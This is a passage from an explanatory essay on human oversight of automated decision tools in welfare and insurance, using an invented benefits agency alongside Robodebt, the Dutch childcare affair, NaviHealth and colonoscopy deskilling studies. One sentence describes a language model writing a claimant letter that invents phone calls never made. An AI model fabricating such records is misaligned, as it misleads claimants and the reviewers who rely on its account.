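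The agency still has to forbid some uses of AI, such as pasting a claimant's medical records into a public chatbot, which could expose her private life. Even then, it can treat someone who reports her own mistake more leniently than someone who hides it. Ye argues for channels through which people can disclose AI use without immediate punishment, and for ways to challenge and repair the work.

### Two letters to a claimant

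The agency also owes an explanation to the person whose money it stops. Suppose a caseworker suspends the payments of another invented claimant, who really does seem to have left out some earnings. A poor statement of reasons might read:

> Your payments have been suspended because our system identified irregularities in your reported income. An officer has reviewed your case in accordance with our procedures. If you disagree with this decision, you may contact us.

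A good one might read:

> I have suspended your payment for August. You told us that you had no earnings in June, but the Hill Street bakery has sent us a payslip for 60 hours of work that month. You did declare work there in May, so I considered whether this was late payment for those hours. The payslip gives dates from 2 to 27 June, so I don't think it was. I rang you on 8 and 10 July but could not reach you. If the dates are wrong, or the hours belong to someone else, please ring me on the number below. I can restart your payment the same day. Our software selected your claim for checking because your income had changed. I compared the documents and made the decision myself.

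The agency could send the first letter to all 600 people whose claims the tool flags each month, including the 320 who have done nothing wrong. It would be just as accurate for them, because the only thing it tells the recipient about her own case is that the system flagged her. It doesn't describe the irregularity, so she can't dispute it. It also doesn't name the officer who reviewed the case, and its passive voice hides who suspended the payments.

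The second letter contains factual claims that could be false. The claimant can reply that she never worked at the bakery in June, or that the payslip belongs to her sister. She can also see which innocent explanation the caseworker considered and why the caseworker rejected it. She knows whom to ring, and that this person can restart the payment.

Writing such a letter also tests the decision. A caseworker writing one to the seasonal worker would have had to name the income the woman had supposedly failed to declare, and in looking for it would have found payslips that matched her declaration. The caseworker could have sent the first letter without opening the payslips.

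A language model could write the second letter in a few seconds and invent the two phone calls it describes, so a well-written letter is no evidence that anyone thought about the case. The colleague who samples decisions should ask to see the payslip and the call log, and ask the caseworker what she would have done if the dates had been in May.

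## Keeping records and letting affected people challenge a decision

A caseworker can probably explain last week's decisions from memory. But when a claimant complains in March about a suspension from August, the caseworker will have handled more than a thousand other flags since then, and the designer may have replaced the model. The agency needs a record that lets someone who was not there work out what the tool did, what the caseworker saw and why she stopped the payment.

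### One decision on record

The invented agency's record of the seasonal worker's suspension might look like this. The software could fill in every row except the reason.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Version 3.2; flags scores of 70 or more; threshold set by the designer at installation |
| Inputs | Declared income for 12 months, payment dates, length of claim; the model does not read payslips |
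| Output | Score of 81; flagged on 4 August |
| Shown on screen | Red banner, "Unexplained income in July", above the file; payslips on the third page |
| Judgement before seeing the output | None; the banner appears as soon as the file opens |
| Judgement afterwards | Suspend payment |
| Reason | "Unexplained income" |
| Time and actions | File open for 1 minute 50 seconds; caseworker did not open the payslips or ring the claimant |
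| Who could have stopped it | Caseworker on 4 August; operations manager until the payment run on 6 August; appeals officer afterwards |

The record should include what was on the screen, which is easy to leave out, because nobody could tell from a score of 81 that the payslips were two pages below a red banner. It should also include the model version, so that the designer can rerun the claim, changing one fact at a time to see what caused the flag. The agency's contract should require the designer to keep old versions, since the claim can't be rerun without the one originally used.

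The caseworker's reason repeats the banner, and she had the file open for less than two minutes, which is fairly strong evidence that she did not check the flag. It does not show whether the tool changed her mind, because nobody asked for her opinion before she saw the banner. The agency could ask caseworkers for their opinions first in a random sample of files. An inquiry can use the last row to look at people other than the caseworker. The operations manager, for example, had two days in which to cancel the suspension, though perhaps nobody had told her about it.

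Some mistakes will not appear in any claimant's file, because people made them when they chose the tool or its settings. Australia's Robodebt programme wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommended that welfare agencies document the assumptions and data behind such programmes. Officials who decide to leave legal advice in draft should record that decision and their reasons. The invented agency's operations manager has to write down how many wrong flags she expects, and she should also date that note and name anyone who objected.

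### What a log cannot show

A log cannot show whether a caseworker understood what she saw or agreed with what she did. Suppose an experienced caseworker and a distracted colleague each open a set of payslips for 20 seconds. The first sees that the payslips match the declaration and the second takes in nothing, but their log entries are identical. A caseworker who thinks a flag is wrong but suspends the payment to avoid an argument with her manager leaves the same entry as one who agrees with the flag. Someone who questions the caseworkers about their decisions has a better chance of telling these cases apart.

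Logs also become less informative once staff know what they measure. If the agency disciplines staff for not opening payslips, everyone will open them, but some still won't read them.

Detailed records also put privacy at risk. They contain claimants' incomes and perhaps their illnesses, and every extra copy makes it easier for somebody to leak them or read them out of curiosity. A log of every click and pause puts staff under surveillance, and a manager may be tempted to rank caseworkers by speed. The agency could let investigators see individual timings, give managers only team totals, and keep timings out of appraisals.

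Deleting records early protects privacy but can leave a claimant without evidence. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Robodebt began in 2015 and pursued suspected overpayments as far back as the tax year 2010–11. Recipients therefore had to account for income from years earlier. An agency that can demand such old evidence from claimants should keep its own evidence for just as long. It could keep the inputs, output, screen and reasons for as long as it can reclaim the money, and delete the clicks and timings after the deadline for appeals.

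### The logging rules in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help providers and deployers monitor the system. Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws, particularly on data protection, require something different. Article 26(6) gives deployers the same duty for the logs they control. The Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 for benefits tools.

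The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems. Those logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. So the designer of the invented agency's system could probably comply by logging the model version, the scores and any faults. An investigator could not learn from that log what the caseworker saw or whether she opened the payslips. And if the agency deleted its logs after six months, they would be gone by the time someone complained in March about a decision from August.

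### What the claimant needs

People who are wrongly suspended need a way to put the mistake right themselves, because even good reviewers miss some errors. In its pilot, the invented agency would have been satisfied with caseworkers who cleared 40 of 53 wrong flags. At that rate, with 320 wrong flags a month, caseworkers would still wrongly suspend nearly 80 people each month.

Affected people first have to know about the decision, preferably before payments stop, when an innocent explanation can still prevent the harm. The notice should mention the tool, because a claimant who does not know that software selected her has no reason to ask whether it made a mistake. She also needs an explanation specific enough to dispute, like the one in the letter about the bakery payslip.

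The caseworker who made the decision should not hear her appeal, since people tend to defend what they have already done. The appeals officer should read the file before looking at the flag, or he may repeat the caseworker's mistake. He also has to decide quickly. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that Australia's welfare department allows itself 49 days for an internal review and sometimes takes much longer. A claimant whose rent is due next week cannot wait that long, so the agency should keep paying her during the review unless it has a strong reason not to.

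It is less clear whether she should be able to appeal against the flag itself. Carney thinks not, at least for tools that only select cases for investigation. A human investigator also has to choose which cases to look at first, and he sees no extra harm when an algorithm does it. He would have regulators check such tools for bias instead. This is reasonable if a flag leads only to a few questions. But if the tool picks the same seasonal workers every summer, they bear a burden that no single appeal against a suspension would remove.

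The appeals officer therefore needs the power to correct payments beyond the one under appeal. If one in ten of the 80 people appealed, the agency would receive eight complaints a month. If it settled them all quickly, it might conclude that the problem was small and the appeals process was working well. It should instead search for similar claims after each successful appeal, such as those where the tool flagged a jump in income and the payslips matched the declaration.

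### Explanations and trade secrets

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system. It covers most of the uses listed in Annex III, including decisions about public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must believe it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision. It does not apply where other EU law already provides a right to an explanation.

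MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI Explainability* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of an international panel of experts disagreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability. This is only a poll of invited experts, but their main argument is sound. A reviewer who cannot understand a recommendation has little choice but to approve it. The claimant needs an explanation even more, because she may be the only person who knows which fact is wrong.

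Designers often object that explaining a score would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this objection in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet told her little more than that it had given certain data about her equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

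An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought the customer should receive the formula, the value attached to each of her characteristics, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the one it had described to her.

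A company cannot refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the customer may see. The judgment also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. This is a good compromise, since somebody independent can check the company's account even if the customer never sees the formula. But it is slow, as the judgment came more than five years after an Austrian court had found that the company owed the customer an explanation.

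The judgment concerns solely automated decisions, which since *SCHUFA* can include scores that someone else relies on heavily. Its suggestion about different data would not help the seasonal worker much. The agency could truthfully tell her that the tool would not have flagged her claim if she had earned half as much in July, but she might take that as advice to work less. It would help her more to learn that the model does not read her payslips, so they had no effect on the score. She could then argue that the agency had ignored the evidence that mattered.

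### Robodebt

Robodebt took benefit recipients' annual income from tax office records, divided it by 26, and treated the result as their income for every fortnight. It then compared that figure with what they had declared. Suppose someone earned 13,000 dollars picking fruit for ten fortnights, declared it all, and claimed benefits for the other 16. Her average is 500 dollars a fortnight, so the system would count 500 dollars as undeclared income in each of the 16 fortnights when she earned nothing.

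According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department then invited the recipient to rebut the inference and demanded repayment if she could not. This reversed the burden of proof, since the state would normally have to show that she owed the money. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* quotes a warning that many disadvantaged people cannot disprove something to the government. The scheme raised 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. At its height it produced about 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously calculated by hand in a year.

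Appeals did reveal the error. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts that Carney ruled against the scheme in March 2017 as a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. He and his colleagues eventually made about 210 such rulings, and the government appealed against none of them. An appeal would have led to a public hearing and a published ruling, whereas the first-level hearings were closed and their reasons unpublished, so the lack of appeals may not have meant that the government accepted the rulings. The department corrected the individual debts and continued the scheme. The official who ran its internal reviews admitted that she had never read a key ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

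Carney calculates that only one in every 2,000 wrong debts reached the tribunal, which would be about 400 debts. People first had to go through two internal reviews, and the department often avoided making the formal decision that would have allowed them to appeal.

Other checks failed too. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded in April 2017 that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation. Carney adds that the Ombudsman's office had doubts about the scheme's legality and left them out of its reports. The scheme ended only in 2019, after a case had reached the Federal Court and the government's own Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful.

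The public paid for most of it. The government had to repay or write off 1.75 billion dollars, and in June 2026 the court approved another 475 million in compensation. Individuals were held to account for much less. The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in March 2026 found serious corrupt conduct by two of them, Wilson and Mark Withnell. Withnell had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet. The anti-corruption commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Scott Morrison, who had authorised work on the proposal as minister. It referred nobody for prosecution because it did not have enough admissible evidence. The Australian Government's *Government Response* assigns "ultimate responsibility" to ministers of the former government, although their political opponents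 wrote it.

Robodebt involved no AI in the usual sense. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who makes this point, and Carney describes Robodebt as little more than an existing process with the human investigators removed. Its calculation, which divided by 26, required no machine learning. The preamble to the EU AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so Articles 12 and 86 would probably not cover a similar system in Europe. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply whether or not the software learns. An agency should therefore apply its own standards for records and appeals to any software that can stop a payment.

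Australia has since replaced the tribunal with one that can publish important rulings and refer systemic problems to ministers, departments and a review council. Departments must report within three months on what they have done. The first referral, in 2024, concerned another error in assigning income to fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly, but the council declined to hold an inquiry. Carney welcomes these changes but doubts that they are fast enough for automated decisions, because so few mistakes reach the tribunal. He has a personal stake in the subject because he was one of the scheme's first critics, but his figures support his view.

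### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud and made them repay large sums, often tens of thousands of euros. Parents had to prove that they had paid every part of their childcare costs. If they could not account for a small amount, they could lose the benefit for the whole year. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the childminding agency they used.

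A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report on the affair, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed politicians, officials and the administrative courts, which had upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years although the law did not require it. Until the highest administrative court changed its position in October 2019, parents could appeal to an independent judge and still lose, because the judge applied the same harsh interpretation as the tax authority. Maarten Bouwmeester, whom Carney cites, gives further reasons why safeguards have failed in automated welfare systems internationally, including complicated redress procedures and a lack of legal aid.

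The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. The state has had to compensate the parents, and the data protection authority fined the tax authority.

AI had a larger role here than in Robodebt, though it was not the main cause. The tax authority used a risk model, trained on past cases, to select applications for officials to check. Until 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the data protection authority found discriminatory. But many parents came under suspicion through ordinary fraud investigations, and the ruinous repayments came from a rule that people had adopted and applied. Removing the model would have made the selection fairer, but it would not have made the repayments smaller.

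### Oversight and the person judged

Most research on human oversight examines whether the person using the tool exercises good judgement. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that this focus leaves out the person being judged. A caseworker might review every flag attentively while claimants have no way to understand, question or influence what she does. The experiments on cognitive forcing, which Ji cites as examples, do measure only the user's decisions.

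The "opting" in Ji's title is the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for big, often irreversible choices that people confront as their own, such as choosing a career. She contrasted it with drifting, in which someone ends up in a new life through inertia or circumstance. Ji argues that AI can make drifting look like opting. A system ranks a person's options or assesses what she is suited to, and she follows its advice or does not appeal. To an outsider she seems to have chosen, although the system influenced which futures looked realistic to her.

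This fits career advice better than benefits, because a claimant who loses her rent money is unlikely to think she chose to lose it. Ji's paper is a philosophical preprint and does not measure how often the illusion occurs. But its warning about people who do not appeal is useful to a benefits agency. Robodebt's officials could have taken the tiny number of tribunal cases as a sign that nearly everyone accepted their debts. The invented agency should ring a random sample of suspended claimants who have not complained and ask whether they understood the letter and why they did not appeal.

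Ji also asks institutions to repair what people lost when an AI-mediated decision went wrong, by keeping durable records, offering second chances and helping people regain opportunities that the decision took away. If the seasonal worker was evicted, repaying her August money will not get her flat back, so the agency might also have to pay her moving costs and write to her next landlord. Ji does not say who should pay or how far such duties extend, and an agency would need limits on both.

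A right to opt out of the tool would give claimants some control, but it could overload the caseworkers. If 5 per cent of the agency's 10,000 claimants opted out and caseworkers spent 45 minutes on each of their claims, the work would take 375 hours a month. The three caseworkers have only 300 hours a month for all their flagged claims. People who opted out would wait longer, which would be hardest on those who needed the money soonest. If the agency instead paid them without any check, dishonest claimants could opt out to avoid scrutiny.

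People who opt out of software are still subject to the rule it applies. An Australian official could have divided a fruit picker's income by 26 with a calculator, and Dutch officials enforced the all-or-nothing rule themselves. The seasonal worker would gain more from a right to have someone read her payslips before her money stops, and she should not have to ask for this check.

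## Checking that reviewers still exercise judgement months later

A right to have someone read the payslips does little good if that person no longer reads them carefully. The invented benefits agency learned from its pilot what three caseworkers could do for a few weeks while the head was paying attention. Six months after launch, they have dealt with 3,600 flags and the head is busy with other things. She needs a way to find out whether they still catch the tool's mistakes.

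### When errors become rare

People tend to check less carefully when they rarely find errors. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes research by Cachon, who treats this as a problem of incentives. If an AI tool is nearly always right, workers reasonably put less effort into reviewing its output because they are unlikely to find an error. It then costs their employer more to keep them checking.

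Suppose a caseworker at the invented agency spends 36 minutes on each file. Since 320 of the 600 flags are wrong, she comes across a wrong one about every 68 minutes. If the designer improved the tool until only 30 of the 600 were wrong, the caseworker would come across one every 12 hours of reading, on average.

The agency should still want the better tool. Caseworkers who catch 75 per cent of 320 wrong flags let 80 through. The improved tool could cause at most 30 wrongful suspensions, even if caseworkers caught none of its errors. But the agency would then be relying on the tool alone, perhaps without knowing it. If an update made the tool flag everyone who had changed banks, the caseworkers might not notice for weeks.

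Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know which outputs to check. The agency can get some of this benefit by telling caseworkers every month which kinds of claim the tool most often gets wrong.

Reliance may also build up with use. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes his own social psychology research, in which people came to rely more over time on tools that gave direct answers than on tools that supported deliberation. When a tool later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors. The article gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the effect, so it is weak evidence for any particular office. But Spatola sensibly concludes that agencies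 should test whether staff can detect a tool's failures after using it for a long time, which a pilot at launch cannot establish.

### When volume grows

Suppose the operations manager takes some other work off the three caseworkers, so each has 120 hours a month for flagged claims instead of 100. Together they have 360 hours, or 36 minutes for each of 600 flags. Reading a file and ringing the claimant takes 45 minutes, but they can often clear a claim without a call, so an average of 36 minutes might be just enough.

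The agency then extends the tool to other regions, and flags rise to 3,000 a month. The same three people now have 7.2 minutes for each claim. They could give 480 claims the full 45 minutes and leave the other 2,520 unread, or skim all 3,000. They no longer have time to ring claimants, although nobody has told them to stop.

Something similar happened at a software company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026). In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging. The study covered 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

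Output per active developer roughly doubled by April 2026. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

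The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers apparently had a fairly fixed capacity for careful work, and the extra pull requests got less scrutiny. The figures also imply that the number of pull requests no human reviewed rose about ninefold.

It is less clear that this did any harm. Reviewers who approved without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, and the automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but point out that this measure would miss security incidents and hard-to-maintain code. They also describe the company as an unusually favourable setting, with no spending limits on AI tools.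 Their review figures are trends over time, which cannot prove what caused the change.

Still, the company's target was the number of merged pull requests, which could not have shown that people were examining a smaller share of the code. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, and deciding in advance which changes may be merged without human review.

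### When targets reward agreement

An employer can weaken oversight more directly by rewarding reviewers who agree with the tool. Ross and Herman (2023) report in *Finalist*, a collection of their articles for the health news outlet STAT, that this happened at NaviHealth, which manages nursing home care for American insurers. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020.

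NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar people in a database of six million and estimates how long she will need to stay in a nursing home. A case manager gathers the medical records, runs the algorithm, and either presses for more care or recommends that the insurer stop paying. One of NaviHealth's doctors makes the final decision.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers in 2022 had a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 per cent of the days the algorithm projected. In 2023 the company narrowed this to less than 1 per cent. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the algorithm projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, together they could stay no more than 101 days. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed ten extra days, the other nine would have to leave a total of nine days early.

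One case manager, who had 27 patients and, during one recent week, 40, told Ross and Herman that it was impossible to handle them all properly. Another, Amber Lynch, said the company had fired her for filing documents late and missing performance goals, including the length-of-stay target.

UnitedHealth said NaviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors make adverse decisions, based on the coverage rules of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1 per cent target was one of several performance measures, that missing it led supervisors to look at the reasons, and that the company did not apply it to an individual patient's care.

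The two sides therefore seem to agree that there was a target, but disagree about how much it influenced decisions. The documents are good evidence for the target, but the evidence for its effects is weaker because it comes mainly from three former employees, one of whom the company had dismissed. Still, someone with such a target would plausibly hesitate to ask for an extension.

A target like this also ruins the evidence an employer would need to check the tool. Case managers may seldom depart from the estimate because it is good or because they are protecting their jobs. Comparing estimated with actual stays would not settle which, because patients whose funding stops on the predicted day often have to leave then or soon after, which makes the prediction look accurate.

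The families of two patients who died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward* (Becker’s) reports that a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims in February 2025 but let two contract claims continue. UnitedHealth's documents had promised that doctors and clinical staff would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say the company broke this promise by using the algorithm. Optum, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, says the algorithm is only a guide and the lawsuit has no merit (Becker’s, *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

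No court has yet decided who is right. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March 2026 by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to 2017 about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about care after a hospital stay. The company must also produce the records of its internal AI review board, but not the algorithm's source code. The order expressly leaves open whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

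The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to file expert evidence supporting a class action. In August the two sides were arguing about whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence based on the "filed rates" doctrine, which can bar claims over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), dated 17 August, treats the decision on a class action as still to come.

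The court considered it relevant whether UnitedHealth had changed its incentives and denial rate when it introduced the tool. The invented agency could make the same comparison if it kept a dated record of every target it set for caseworkers. If suspensions rose in the month it began rewarding closed files, it would have good reason to suspect that the reward was the cause.

### When skills fade

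Reviewers may also lose the ability to do the task without the tool, and with it the ability to notice when the tool is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested doctors for this loss.

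In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres did without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The fall of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

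But the study was not a randomised trial. According to the review, the patients may have differed between the two periods, and the season or some other trend could have affected the results. The review presents the finding as an early signal.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

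| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. The inexperienced doctors did better while using AI, but afterwards they were neither better nor worse than before.

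This weakens the case for a general loss of skill but does not refute it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the earlier odds. That range excludes a decline as large as the Polish study's best estimate of 0.69 but includes smaller declines. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which might have hidden some loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The two studies also counted different kinds of growth.

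An agency cannot infer much about its caseworkers from either study, because reading payslips differs from searching for polyps. But the agency could copy the method both studies used, measuring how well people work without the tool before they start using it and again months later.

### Five measures

The head of the invented agency could track five figures, each of which can be misleading. Suppose an audit finds the following for the first and sixth months, with the number of flags still at 600.

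| Invented agency | Month 1 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 320 | 320 |
| Flags that caseworkers overrode | 260 | 60 |
| Overrides that were right | 240 | 57 |
| Override rate | 43% | 10% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 92% | 95% |
| Share of wrong flags caught | 75% | 18% |

The *override rate* is the share of AI recommendations that reviewers reject or change. ThinkTech's *Overreliance on AI*, a guide for organisations, lists a low rate as a sign of over-reliance. That fits this agency, where more than half the flags are wrong but caseworkers overrode only a tenth of all flags. If the designer had improved the tool so that only 60 flags were wrong, however, a 10 per cent override rate would be about right. The entropy measure from the pilot has the same ambiguity. A high override rate can also mislead, if caseworkers clear claims without reading them because clearing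 is quicker than suspending.

The *share of overrides that were right* helps to detect careless clearing, but it went up between the two months even though the number of people wrongly suspended rose from 80 to 263. By the sixth month the caseworkers were overriding only the most obvious mistakes, so their overrides were nearly always right. To find the mistakes they missed, the agency has to investigate a random sample of the suspensions as well as the overrides.

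*Time per case* is easy to collect, but a fall in the average from 30 minutes to four may mean only that the screen now shows declared income next to the payslip total. A long time doesn't prove that a reviewer was careful either, because elapsed time includes waiting. At the software company, pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones, even as a smaller share of all pull requests received a written comment. The head would learn more by looking for files that a caseworker closed too quickly to have read, such as ten-page files closed in under a minute.

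*Seeded errors* are known mistakes placed among real cases to test whether reviewers catch them. The agency could take 20 old claims that the tool flagged but investigators later cleared, change the names and dates, and mix them in with the month's files. The software would have to stop any suspension of a seeded claim from reaching the payment system. Caseworkers should know that the agency does this, but not which claims are seeded. At 36 minutes each, the 20 claims would take 12 of the 360 hours.

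Suppose the caseworkers catch 12 of the 20 seeded claims, or 60 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their true rate is about 36 to 81 per cent, so the head cannot tell whether they still meet the pilot's standard of roughly 75 per cent. She can tell even less about any one caseworker, who will have seen about seven of them.

After six months of similar results she would have 72 out of 120. That is still 60 per cent, but the interval is now about 51 to 69, which is clearly below the standard. However, she has waited half a year, and a six-month average can hide a decline during that time. Detecting a fall from 75 to 60 per cent between two periods fairly reliably takes about 150 seeded claims in each. An office with three caseworkers cannot spare the time for that, so it has to combine small tests with other evidence.

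Seeded errors also test only the mistakes somebody thought of. If they all involve seasonal workers, caseworkers may learn to look for fruit farms and miss other mistakes. Because the seeded errors are all claims flagged wrongly, they provide no information about the 120 irregular claims the tool misses each month.

*Unaided performance on sample cases* can cover both kinds of mistake. Every three months, each caseworker could assess ten old claims without seeing the flags or scores, including some claims the tool missed. People try harder in a test, so they may do better than in their usual work. Individual results also vary widely. One of the experienced Norwegian doctors went from finding polyps in 14 per cent of examinations to finding them in 28 per cent, and another went from 36 to 29 per cent, although the group's rate hardly changed. The head should therefore look at the team's results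 over several rounds before she worries about one person's.

A decline in unaided skill isn't always a problem; few people mind that accountants have become slower at long division. But a caseworker can catch a wrong flag only by working out for herself what the payslips show, so she needs to keep that skill even if the tool is always available.

### What to do when a measure fails

As in the pilot, the head should decide beforehand which results will make her act. If caseworkers catch 75 per cent of wrong flags overall, they will still catch 12 or fewer of 20 seeded errors in about one month in ten, and ten or fewer in about one month in 70. She might repeat the test with more claims if they catch 11 or 12, and act at once if they catch ten or fewer.

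If caseworkers do well in quiet weeks and badly in busy ones, the likely cause is volume. Reviewing 3,000 flags a month at 45 minutes each would take 2,250 hours, or about 19 caseworkers. The operations manager again has to hire people or raise the threshold, this time until about 480 flags remain. A higher threshold would miss more irregular claims, but that is less of an objection here because caseworkers with 7.2 minutes a file weren't reliably separating irregular claims from the others.

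If caseworkers do well on unaided samples but let the same kinds of mistake through in their daily work, they have kept the skill and are not using it. The head should then look at the targets. She could stop counting closed files in appraisals and make sure no manager's bonus depends on the number of suspensions. Following Cachon's argument, she could go further and reward people for checking, for example by giving credit for each seeded error they catch. Caseworkers could earn that credit by clearing every claim, but she could prevent this by including some truly irregular claims and taking credit away for releasing them.

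If the unaided results are falling too, the caseworkers need practice. Each could review ten randomly chosen real claims a month without a flag or score, which would take the three of them 22.5 hours in total at 45 minutes a claim. This would also find some irregular claims the tool misses, but not many, since only about one in 80 unflagged claims is irregular. Given the Norwegian results, the agency might start with a few claims each and add more only if the samples show a decline.

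If the results stay poor after these changes, the head should withdraw the tool from decisions about suspension. Reviewers choosing claims at random would then find far fewer irregular ones, about 19 in 480, compared with 224 of 480 that the tool had flagged. She could keep some of the tool's benefit by using flags only to decide whom to ask for payslips. She can withdraw the tool only if somebody can still assess a claim without it, which is another reason to keep up the unaided work.

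She also has to consider the people whose claims were reviewed while the checks were failing. If caseworkers were catching 60 per cent of the 320 wrong flags a month instead of 75 per cent, they were wrongly suspending about 128 people a month instead of 80. Better results next month will not help those already wrongly suspended, so the agency should reopen the suspensions made since the last good test, starting with claimants who are still without their money.

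## Investigating a harm and dividing responsibility for it

When the invented benefits agency discovers that it wrongly stopped the seasonal worker's money, an investigator has to find out why and who should answer for it. The investigator will probably be biased against the caseworker at first, because her name is on the suspension and the log records that she closed the file in under two minutes. The designer chose the tool's training data long ago, and the file has no record of that choice.

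### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, but this protects the technology and harms the operator.

One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 en route from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without them, so it handed control to the pilots and switched off the protections that normally prevent a stall. One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires pushing it down. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

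Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to save the plane. But the plane's design made their mistake harder to notice. Neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls, so one pushed forward while the other pulled back. When the angle of the wings to the oncoming air became extreme, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped announcing a stall. Lowering the nose was the right action, but each time a pilot did it, the reading became valid again and the warning returned.

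American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish thinks the rules for certifying autopilots encourage this. An autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

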